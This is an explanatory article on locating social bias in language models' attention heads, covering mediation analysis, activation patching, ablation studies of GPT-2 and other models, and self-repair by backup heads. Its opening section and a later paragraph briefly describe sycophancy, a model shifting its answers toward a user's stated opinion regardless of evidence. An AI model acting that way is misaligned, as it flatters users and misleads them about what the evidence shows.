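# Locating social bias inside language models whose components compensate for and oppose one another

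## What does it mean to say that a bias sits in one part of a model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Suppose that, given "The nurse said that", a model rates "she" as much more likely than "he". The prompt doesn't mention the nurse's sex, so the preference comes from associations the model learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find out which parts of the model produce a preference like this one. They often conclude that "the bias lives in head H", where a head is one of the model's many small parts. That phrase can express at least five different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

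The nurse prompt is a case of stereotyping because the output follows a generalisation about a group rather than anything in the text. Unequal treatment of groups is a wider category. If changing only the applicant's name in a loan request changes the model's decision, the model treats groups unequally even if it never states a stereotype. A sycophantic model shifts its answer toward the user's stated opinion, whatever the evidence, and a politically slanted model consistently favours one side on contested questions. All of these biases are socially sensitive because they can harm people, and the output alone may not reveal their cause. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on the request being toxic, or merely on its mentioning a demographic group.

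### From a prompt to a score

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "The nurse said that" gives four. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of component.

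Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "that", a head computes a weight for every token so far, transforms each token's vector, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. If "nurse" gets most of the weight, the head moves information about the nurse to the position where the model predicts the next word. One set of learned numbers determines which tokens get the weight, and a separate set determines what the head copies from them. A head can therefore put all its weight on "nurse" and still pass on no information related to gender.

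An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons measures how well the current vector matches some pattern and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the match. At the position of "nurse", the layer might add associations with hospitals, uniforms and women.

Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector they work on. They add to it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. At the last position, with $e$ for the vector of the token "that" and $o_c$ for the output of component $c$, the final sum is

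$$r = e + \sum_c o_c .$$

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, but every later layer takes as its input the sum of what the earlier layers have added. Changing an early term of the sum may therefore change any later term, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty in locating a bias.

Two steps remain. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, both before each component takes its input and once more at the end. The model then compares the result with one learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score, its logit. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. The bias margin is the logit of the stereotyped continuation minus the logit of the contrasting one:

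$$m = \text{logit}(\text{she}) - \text{logit}(\text{he}).$$

At a margin of 0 the two words are equally likely, and at a margin of 1 "she" is about 2.7 times as likely as "he". Researchers dispute how well any such number captures bias, but it is useful for studying a model's internals. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to most other measures, partly because a component that raises both words' logits equally doesn't change the difference. They also warn that indiscriminate damage to a model can change it. This can mislead a study of bias, because a broken model with no preference between any two words has a margin of 0, as a fair model would.

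The other advantage is that the margin is nearly a sum. Let $d$ be the learned vector for "she" minus the one for "he", and let $s$ be the factor by which the last normalisation divides. Leaving out some learned constants,

$$m \approx \frac{e \cdot d}{s} + \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot d}{s}.$$

The term for head H is its direct effect, which is what H's own output adds to the final score, leaving out its influence on later components. A direct effect of +0.8 on the nurse prompt means that H's output by itself favors "she" over "he" by 0.8 logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation under its usual name, direct logit attribution. The calculation needs only one run of the model, but it can mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines one way this happens, in which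 a later component may erase what an earlier head added without changing that head's measured direct effect.

### Taking an output away, or swapping it

Direct effects describe a model that runs undisturbed. To find out what depends on H, researchers interfere with it.

Ablation replaces a component's output and then runs the rest of the model as usual. Zero ablation replaces H's output with zeros, so the model continues from "The nurse said that" as though H had added nothing. Mean ablation uses H's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses H's output on an unrelated input, such as "The train left at". Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeros can also push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. A fall in the margin may then reflect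 that unusual state more than the absence of H.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a contrasting prompt, chosen to differ only in the respect under study. "The engineer said that" matches the nurse prompt except for the occupation. In noising, researchers run the nurse prompt with H's output from the engineer prompt and check whether "she" loses its lead. In denoising, they run the engineer prompt with H's output from the nurse prompt and check whether "she" gains. (Some authors, including Heimersheim and Nanda, also call noising "resample ablation.") Both methods detect only the effects of what differs between the two prompts, so they miss a head that responds the same way to any occupation.

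Mueller and colleagues treat a component as a mediator, something that stands between a cause and its effect, and measure its importance by the indirect effect. This is the margin with H at its natural value minus the margin with H at another value:

$$\text{IE}_H = m(\text{nurse}) - m(\text{nurse},\ H \leftarrow \text{its output on "engineer"}).$$

The indirect effect is called "indirect" because it runs from the prompt to the score through H. It includes what H adds to the score directly and everything that later components do differently because of H. A head with a direct effect of zero can therefore have a large indirect effect.

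A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. For the nurse prompt, an early MLP layer might add feminine associations at "nurse", a head in the middle of the model might copy them to "that", and a late MLP layer might turn them into a higher logit for "she". Researchers don't have to show that a circuit is the smallest one that would produce the behaviour, and it doesn't have to be unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists going from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as one of the field's common overstatements.

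### Five claims in one phrase

With these tools it is possible to say what each reading of "the bias lives in head H" would require.

| Claim | What would support it on the nurse prompt |
|---|---|
| H encodes the information | A simple classifier can tell from H's output whether the prompt named a nurse or an engineer |
| H contributes to the output | H has a positive direct effect on the margin |
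| H is necessary | The margin shrinks or disappears when ablation or noising takes away H's usual output |
| H is sufficient | The margin appears in the engineer run when denoising supplies H's output from the nurse run |
| H is the best place to intervene | Changing H removes the margin at less cost to other behaviour than changing anything else would |

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, similarly distinguishes kinds of evidence about a head and argues that a head can pass the weaker tests without passing the stronger ones. Small invented cases are enough to show how one claim can be true while another is false.

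A classifier (a "probe") might recover the occupation from H's output without error, even though the information sits in a part of the vector that no later component uses and that does not affect the logits of "she" and "he". H would then encode the occupation, but the model would not use it. Similarly, *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information in one brain area plays no role in behaviour if it is not available to the rest of the system. Some philosophers would make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, on which a system represents a property for a task only if it uses the information to perform that task. To test for use in practice, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the information and measuring what changes.

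A head can also contribute without encoding anything relevant. Suppose H adds the same vector after every prompt, and that vector favours "she" by half a logit. Zero ablation lowers the nurse margin by about that much. Mean ablation and noising change nothing, because H's average output and its output on the engineer prompt are the same as its output on the nurse prompt. Someone who ran only the zero ablation would wrongly conclude that H encodes a stereotype about nurses, even though H favours "she" just as much after "The engineer said that".

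A part can also contribute to the margin without being necessary for it. H may add 0.8 logits in the normal run, but when researchers remove it, another head may add 0.8 that it did not add before, leaving the margin unchanged. This is called self-repair. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if the effect of removing one part depends on whether another part is present, importance is not a property of a single part. The reverse case, in which a part is necessary but has no direct effect, is more ordinary. For example, an early head copies "nurse" to the position of "that" in a form that does not affect pronouns until a late MLP layer converts it. The head's direct effect is zero, but removing it makes the margin collapse.

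A head can be necessary for a bias without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two heads, G and H, both carry the occupation to a late MLP layer, which raises "she" only when both signals indicate a nurse. Noising either head destroys the margin, so each is necessary, but denoising H alone in the engineer run has no effect because G still carries "engineer". If either signal is enough, denoising H alone produces the margin, so H is sufficient, but noising H alone leaves the margin intact. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two arrangements, an AND gate and an OR gate, to explain why noising and denoising are not symmetric and often give different results for the same head without either result being wrong.

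Even a positive result from denoising shows only that H is sufficient when the rest of the model is working too. The patch may also carry unintended information. H's output on the nurse prompt could include a general hospital setting, which could itself make "she" more likely. Quirke therefore asks for control patches that separate the specific content from the broad context of the source prompt.

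The part of a model that produces a bias may not be the best place to correct it. Head H may be both necessary and sufficient for the nurse margin and also carry gender in "My sister said that", where "she" is correct. Deleting H would then remove the stereotype but also damage the model's grammar. A developer could instead add a constant vector to the last layer's output that lowers "she" relative to "he" until the nurse margin is gone. This works even if the last layer had no part in producing the bias, though it also pushes the engineer prompt further toward "he". Joshi and colleagues would call such a vector a control handle, as distinct from the mechanism the model itself uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises the related concern that a patch can change an output without showing where the model represents the concept. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase,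 Bansal and colleagues, 2023) concludes that knowing where a model stores a fact is little help in choosing which layer to edit.

### What depends on getting it right

Kadem and Zheng name accountability in high-stakes domains as one reason to study mechanisms, and imprecise claims about mechanisms can mislead an audit. Suppose a regulator asks a lender to show that its model does not use an applicant's sex. The lender ablates the suspected head, sees no change in the margin, and reports that the head plays no part. If a backup component took over the head's function, the report is false, and the lender will search for the bias in the wrong place. If the margin falls instead, the lender may be at least as tempted to declare the bias found without checking whether the head carried something much more general, such as which word is the subject of the sentence. The same stereotype may then reach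 the output by another route when the wording changes.

A repair based on a wrong attribution can fail in more than one way. Removing a head that has a backup reduces the model's ability somewhat without making it fairer, and removing a head that was working against the bias makes the bias worse. Even a correct attribution does not guarantee a good repair. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model or task may not carry over to another. In the case of sycophancy, removing even a correctly identified head can be a problem, because the head that carries the user's stated opinion toward a flattering answer may also be the one the model needs to tell the user which part of that opinion is wrong.

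## Which heads have been blamed for gender bias and stereotypes, and how were they found?

Most attempts to identify the heads behind a social bias began with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough to test one at a time. Between 2020 and 2023, five research groups published lists or maps of the heads involved in gender bias or stereotypes, mostly in GPT-2 small and models of similar size. The lists agree only in part, largely because the groups measured different things.

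### How mediation analysis divides up an effect

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its method from the statistics of medical treatment. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease, mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect on the disease that runs through the aspirin from the rest. In a language model, a change to the prompt plays the role of the drug, and a head can play the role of the aspirin.

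Their measure of bias for a prompt $u$ is a ratio of probabilities:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical} \mid u)}.$$

In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time, so $y \approx 0.14$. The researchers then replace "nurse" with "man", a change they call set-gender. Now "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, and $y$ rises to about 13.1. (The bias margin falls from about +2.0 to −2.6.) The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, with "null" standing for the unchanged prompt:

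$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1 \approx \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

To find out how much of this runs through a component $z$, they mix the two runs. For the natural indirect effect, the prompt still says "nurse", but $z$ takes the value it would have if the prompt said "man". For the natural direct effect, the prompt says "man" and $z$ keeps its value from the nurse run:

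$$\text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\, z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1.$$

All three are averages over many prompts. If swapping the state of one head doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that head's indirect effect would be 1, or about 1% of the total.

The natural indirect effect is the indirect effect from noising, measured as a proportional change in the ratio instead of a difference in the margin. The natural direct effect counts everything the new prompt does through routes that avoid $z$, so a head that has nothing to do with gender has a natural direct effect as large as the total effect. This is easy to confuse with a component's direct effect on the margin, which is a different quantity.

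### Ten heads out of 144

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used more complicated prompts from the WinoBias test set, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" makes sense if "she" is the farmer. They measured bias as the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", and changed "she" to "he" in the prompt. They swapped only a head's attention weights, not its whole output, so a head whose weights are the same after either pronoun scores zero, whatever it copies from the words it attends to.

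In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The researchers then built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that raised the group's joint effect the most. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. A copy of the model with random, untrained weights showed no such concentration. Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right, showed a similar pattern. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks, depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

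Of the three heads with the largest effects, head 5-10 (layer 5, head 10) attends to the stereotypical candidate, the nurse in this example. Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that candidate, and head 4-6 attends to the other person. Jesse Vig had already identified head 5-10 in 2019, from visualizations of its attention, as one that links pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Its general function may therefore be to determine who "she" refers to, and the stereotype may be one of the cues it uses when the grammar is ambiguous.

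Vig and colleagues report that many heads reduce the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net total. Ten heads could match that total while dozens of others push it up and down and roughly cancel out. Showing that the other 134 heads don't matter would require changing all of them, leaving the ten alone, and seeing no difference. The experiment does support two of the claims that "lives in" can express. Each top head's usual attention pattern is partly necessary for the stereotyped reading, and the ten patterns together are sufficient to move the output as far as all 144 do, provided the rest of the model is working.

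The effect the researchers divided up was small. In GPT-2 small, changing "she" to "he" raised the ratio by about 25% on average across the 87 examples they kept after dropping those with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. Across all 160 examples, the average was 11.5%.

Vig and colleagues also checked whether the heads act independently by adding up the indirect effects of single heads and comparing the sum with the effect of changing all heads at once. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, and the researchers concluded that heads mostly work independently and capture different aspects of the bias. Testing heads one at a time would be safe if they were generally independent, but this comparison can't establish that, because the sum is close to the joint effect whenever the changes are small, and interactions between heads can cancel out in the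 total.

Their results for "neurons" were very different. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream at the position of the profession, not one of the neurons inside an MLP layer. For these tests they built simple prompts like "The nurse said that" from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the single-neuron effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The researchers describe this as synergy, but the choice of scale could account for much of the gap. Suppose ten parts each move the score by 0.5 logits toward "he", with no interaction. Each part alone multiplies the ratio by 1.65, an effect of 0.65, so the ten effects sum to 6.5. Together they multiply the ratio by 148, an effect of 147.

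### Different heads in the same model

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) also studied GPT-2 small, using 5,083 prompts like "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they made a counterpart that replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man", or a stereotypically male one with "woman". They swapped the full outputs of heads at the last position in the prompt and compared three ways of searching for the heads that matter for gender bias.

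The first was mediation analysis, in which they ranked the heads by their individual indirect effects and kept the top ten. They point out that this ranking assumes each head's importance doesn't depend on the others. The second was automated circuit discovery, which tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces what passes along a connection with its value from the counterpart prompt, and deletes the connection if the gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns changes by less than 0.01. The connections that remain form the circuit.

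The third method, which they call DiffMask+, learns a mask over all 144 heads at once. Each head $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that blends its normal output $h_i$ with its output $\tilde{h}_i$ on the counterpart prompt:

$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\, h_i + m_i\, \tilde{h}_i .$$

Training adjusts these numbers to reverse the model's preference between the pronouns as strongly as possible, while penalizing the use of more than about ten heads and any disturbance to the model's other predictions. Because the heads change together, the mask can in principle find heads that affect this preference only in combination.

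Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. Three random sets of ten heads out of 144 would share about 0.05 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But all three methods relied on swapping and used the same prompts and counterparts. Their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the search procedure, but it can't show that other prompts would lead to the same heads.

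Most of the heads Chintam and colleagues found were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. WinoBias tests whom a pronoun refers to, while the profession prompts test which pronoun comes next. They suggest that the late heads move gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The difference in method may matter just as much, since Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights and Chintam and colleagues swapped outputs. A head that attends equally to "nurse" and to "man", and copies the gender it finds there, would show no effect when its attention weights are swapped but a large effect when its output is swapped.

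The counterpart prompts also make it harder to say that these heads encode a stereotype. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an association with women, but it also adds a word that is male by definition. A head might add nothing to either pronoun after "nurse" and 1 logit to "he" after "man". Swapping its output into the nurse run would lower the margin by 1, giving the head a high score even though it did not contribute to the model's preference for "she". "The engineer said that" would be a stricter contrast, since neither profession determines the person's sex. The three searches do show that the selected heads can carry gender to the prediction and that later computation uses it. The heads are therefore plausible causes of the nurse margin, but it remains uncertain whether they are necessary for it.

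### Retraining the selected heads

Chintam and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had identified are a good place to intervene. They trained GPT-2 small further on 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, letting only one part of the model change each time. In the first three columns below, each score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 0.50 means no preference. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better. Figures for the retrained models are averages over five training runs.

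| Part of the model they retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| Top ten from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 |
| Top ten from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

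The strongest evidence for the selected heads comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs about gender stereotypes in general. Retraining those heads lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.56 or 0.55, while retraining random heads didn't change it. On WinoBias the selected heads did no better than random ones. The profession prompts are a weaker test because the researchers had used them to choose the heads, and on these prompts the DiffMask+ heads only matched the last four attention layers. Retraining the selected heads also harmed the model's general ability about as much as retraining random ones, raising perplexity by about four points in both cases. Retraining the whole model raised it by more than ten, so the smaller increase seems to come from retraining fewer parameters.

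One of the three measures provides modest evidence that these heads are a better place to intervene than other heads. This is only indirect evidence about where the bias comes from, since retraining can teach a head to offset a preference that arises elsewhere.

### Scores that don't depend on the next word

Two other studies from 2023 ranked heads by something other than the model's predictions. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, used the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which looks at the vectors a model produces for words in context. For a word $w$ such as "emotional", let $s(w)$ be its average similarity to feminine words like "she" and "woman" minus its average similarity to masculine ones. With $X$ for a set of words stereotypically linked to women and $Y$ for a set linked to men, the score is

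$$|\text{SEAT}| = \frac{\left|\,\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\,\right|}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \cup Y}.$$

The researchers multiplied the output of each head $j$ in layer $i$ by a number $m_{i,j}$, which is 1 in the normal model, and computed the slope of the score with respect to it:

$$b_{i,j} = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial\, m_{i,j}}.$$

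A positive slope means that weakening the head slightly would lower the measured bias, and a negative slope means that it would raise it. Yang and colleagues call heads with positive slopes biased. Their method takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for every head, and they applied it to LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters as well as to GPT-2 small and BERT-base. BERT-base also has 144 heads, of which 45 had positive slopes for gender. These 45 were spread across all layers, and most of the 144 slopes were close to zero. GPT-2 small had more heads with strongly negative slopes than BERT-base did, and a much lower overall SEAT score (0.351 against 1.35).

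A slope describes the effect of a small change to one head while every other head is at full strength. It may not predict the effect of removing that head entirely, or of removing many heads at once. Masking the three highest-scoring heads in BERT lowered SEAT from 1.35 to 1.21, and masking all 45 biased heads also gave 1.21. If the scores added up, masking the other 42 heads would have lowered SEAT further.

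Yang and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use SEAT. They took 500 sentences containing a gender stereotype and swapped the gendered word, changing "women are emotional", for example, to "men are emotional". In one BERT head, this swap reduced the attention between "emotional" and the gendered word from 0.0167 to 0.0073. On average, the biased heads gave significantly more attention to the gendered word in the original sentences than in the altered ones ($t = 3.18$ in BERT and $2.90$ in GPT-2 small), while the other heads showed no significant difference ($t = -1.48$ and $0.21$). The comparison discounts heads that link any gendered word to any adjective. But if most of the sentences were about women, a head that just attends more to "women" than to "men" would also pass the test.

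The attention test supports the claim that the biased heads encode something related to the stereotype, and the slopes suggest that these heads contribute to associations between word vectors in the final layer. Neither test measures whether the same heads make the model more likely to write "she" after "nurse".

In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, RoBERTa, and two sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5. They froze the part of each model that reads the text and trained a classifier on top of it to tell stereotypical sentences from others. They then measured how much each head contributes to the classifier's accuracy, rather than to the model's own output, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. They masked every head, restored the heads one by one in a random order, and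 recorded how much the accuracy changed as each came back. A head's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, which the researchers estimated from 250 random ones.

Shapley values handle redundancy better than removing one head at a time. Suppose two heads carry the same information, so that accuracy is 0.7 with either or both of them and 0.5 with neither. Removing one head changes nothing, so testing heads singly would miss both. If the heads are instead restored in random order, the first to return raises accuracy by 0.2 and the second adds nothing. Each head is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1.

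About 15% to 30% of the heads accounted for most of the classifier's accuracy, and in BERT and RoBERTa the strongest were usually in layers 9 to 12. But even a fair division of credit among heads for *detecting* stereotypes doesn't explain why a model scores stereotyped words higher. A head that responds to a stereotype by lowering the stereotyped word's score would be just as useful to the classifier as one that raises it. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that these heads encode information about stereotypes.

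The information may not even be about stereotypes. Ma and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite stereotypical sentences from three standard datasets, reversing the emotional tone but keeping the stereotype. The classifiers changed their answers in 56% to 92% of cases, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise unpleasant sentences. The researchers then built a fourth dataset with subtler examples. The ranking of heads also depended heavily on the dataset. Within one model, rankings from different datasets had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42, compared with 0.96 or more when only the random seed changed. The researchers suspect that many heads do similar work, so different ones can rank highly on different datasets. They found that removing heads with low rankings on one dataset usually reduced accuracy on another only slightly, which supports this explanation.

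They did look for a link between the heads and the models' own preferences, and report that pruning the top-ranked heads improved a combined score for fairness and language ability in all six models. The link may not hold elsewhere. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B and found that ablating the top-ranked neurons within such heads barely changed the stereotyped output.

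### Does the list survive debiasing?

A list of heads applies only to one set of weights, which further training changes. Yang and colleagues examined four versions of BERT that other researchers had debiased. In three of them, some of the heads that had most strongly reduced bias in the original model now had positive scores, perhaps because the debiasing had disturbed heads that were helping.

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, had earlier used Vig's method to compare GPT-2 small before and after treatment. One version had trained on text with the gendered words exchanged, so that "her study" became "his study". Another had trained with more dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Further versions had also learned to detect toxic comments. On profession prompts, the average total effect fell from 2.9 in the original model to 2.0 with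 exchanged words and 1.9 with dropout. (Vig and colleagues had reported 112 for the original model, with 17 templates instead of four, which gives some idea of how unstable this average is.)

The heads with the largest effects on WinoBias changed too. They were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on exchanged words, and in layer 10 in a model trained only to detect toxic comments. Like Vig's, these indirect effects are evidence about whether a head's attention pattern is necessary, but only in the version of the model tested. If the shift is real, a developer who debiases a model can't keep monitoring the heads that mattered before.

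The evidence for the shift is thin, however. Jeoung and Diesner present it as a qualitative finding and illustrate it with the top three heads of each model on a single pair of sentences, about a driver and a housekeeper. Their results for the original model also conflict with those of Vig and colleagues, who found its top heads in layers 4 and 5. Head 5-10, one of Vig's three strongest, is among Jeoung and Diesner's top heads only after the model has trained on exchanged words. Even then, it gives a weight of about 0.5 to part of the word "housekeeper" when the pronoun is "she", and about 0.2 when it is "he". Because the two analyses disagree about the original model, some of the apparent movement between layers may come from how the researchers measured it.

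## How does a model make up for a missing head?

Searches that change one head at a time understate a head's role when self-repair makes up for the change. Researchers understand self-repair best in a task unrelated to bias, where they know fairly precisely what the removed heads did.

### Name movers and their backups

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject's name. This difference works like a bias margin, with "Mary" and "John" in place of "she" and "he".

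Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which work in roughly three steps. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a final group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. GPT-2 small has three name movers, heads 9-6, 9-9 and 10-0. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

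The researchers had found the name movers by working backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the replacement reach the logits only by routes that pass through no other head. They call this path patching. The name movers had the largest positive effects. (Two other heads had large negative effects, because they write against the name they attend to.)

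Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages over sentences with unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name comes next but not which one. The margin fell by only 5%, much less than expected if the name movers produced the answer. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the correct name to the output, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". The label describes what these heads do after the removal. In the undamaged model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

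In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how work shifts between components. They added up the direct effects on the margin before and after setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero. The row for everything else was calculated by subtraction.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
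| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Before the removal, the name movers accounted for nearly the whole margin. Removing them would have cut the margin to about 0.05 without compensation, but it fell only to 2.29. Anyone who judged these heads by ablation alone would conclude that they hardly matter.

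The official backups supplied only half of the compensation, and the remaining 133 heads supplied the rest. Together, those 133 heads went from opposing the correct name to supporting it. They include the two heads that write against the name movers' output, which probably had less to oppose once the name movers were gone. The list of backups also looks incomplete. Wang and colleagues chose to stop at eight, and Gong and colleagues found two more heads, 11-1 and 11-6, that have a name mover's attention pattern and also seem to contribute to the compensation.

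Compensation starts well before the name movers fail completely. When Gong and colleagues reduced the outputs of all three by a quarter, the margin should have fallen by about 0.63 logits, judging by the heads' direct effects, but it fell by only 0.08. The backups' outputs grew steadily as the reduction increased from a quarter to a half and beyond, while randomly chosen heads barely changed. A researcher therefore can't avoid self-repair by weakening a head instead of removing it.

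A larger direct effect after the removal doesn't prove that the backups maintain the margin, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while fixing the eight backups at their outputs from the undamaged model. The margin fell by 0.57 logits more than it did when only the name movers were removed. The backups' direct effect had grown by twice that much, which suggests that other components compensate when the backups can't.

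### Repair in a model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, which might teach a network to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla type that had trained without dropout, so this explanation can't apply to it. They gave it 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements.

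The researchers measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred next token and by how much that logit fell after resample ablation of the layer. Ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use, so the fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, but in most layers it was smaller.

Later layers made up for the loss by changing what they did. After McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, for example, the heads in layer 20 raised the correct token's score more than before. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. The researchers named the first response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored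 about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the response was nearly linear in the ablated layer's direct effect, with a straight line accounting for 92% of the variation between prompts.

After ablations in earlier layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers. The experiment removed all the heads in a layer at once and covered only factual recall, so it doesn't show how much a model compensates for the loss of a single head on ordinary text.

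### How much repair is there for a single head?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, addressed both points. They used ordinary text from the Pile, a large training dataset, and applied resample ablation to one head at a time. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the logit that the head's own direct effect (DE) doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

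Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablation reduces this contribution to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the model has made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit instead rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda don't count that last case as repair, because later components work less well without the head.

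The formula also applies to a margin. In Gong and colleagues' IOI measurements, self-repair is $-0.28 - (-2.52) = 2.24$, or 89% of what the name movers had contributed.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, especially in later layers. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. Repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between heads in the same layer.

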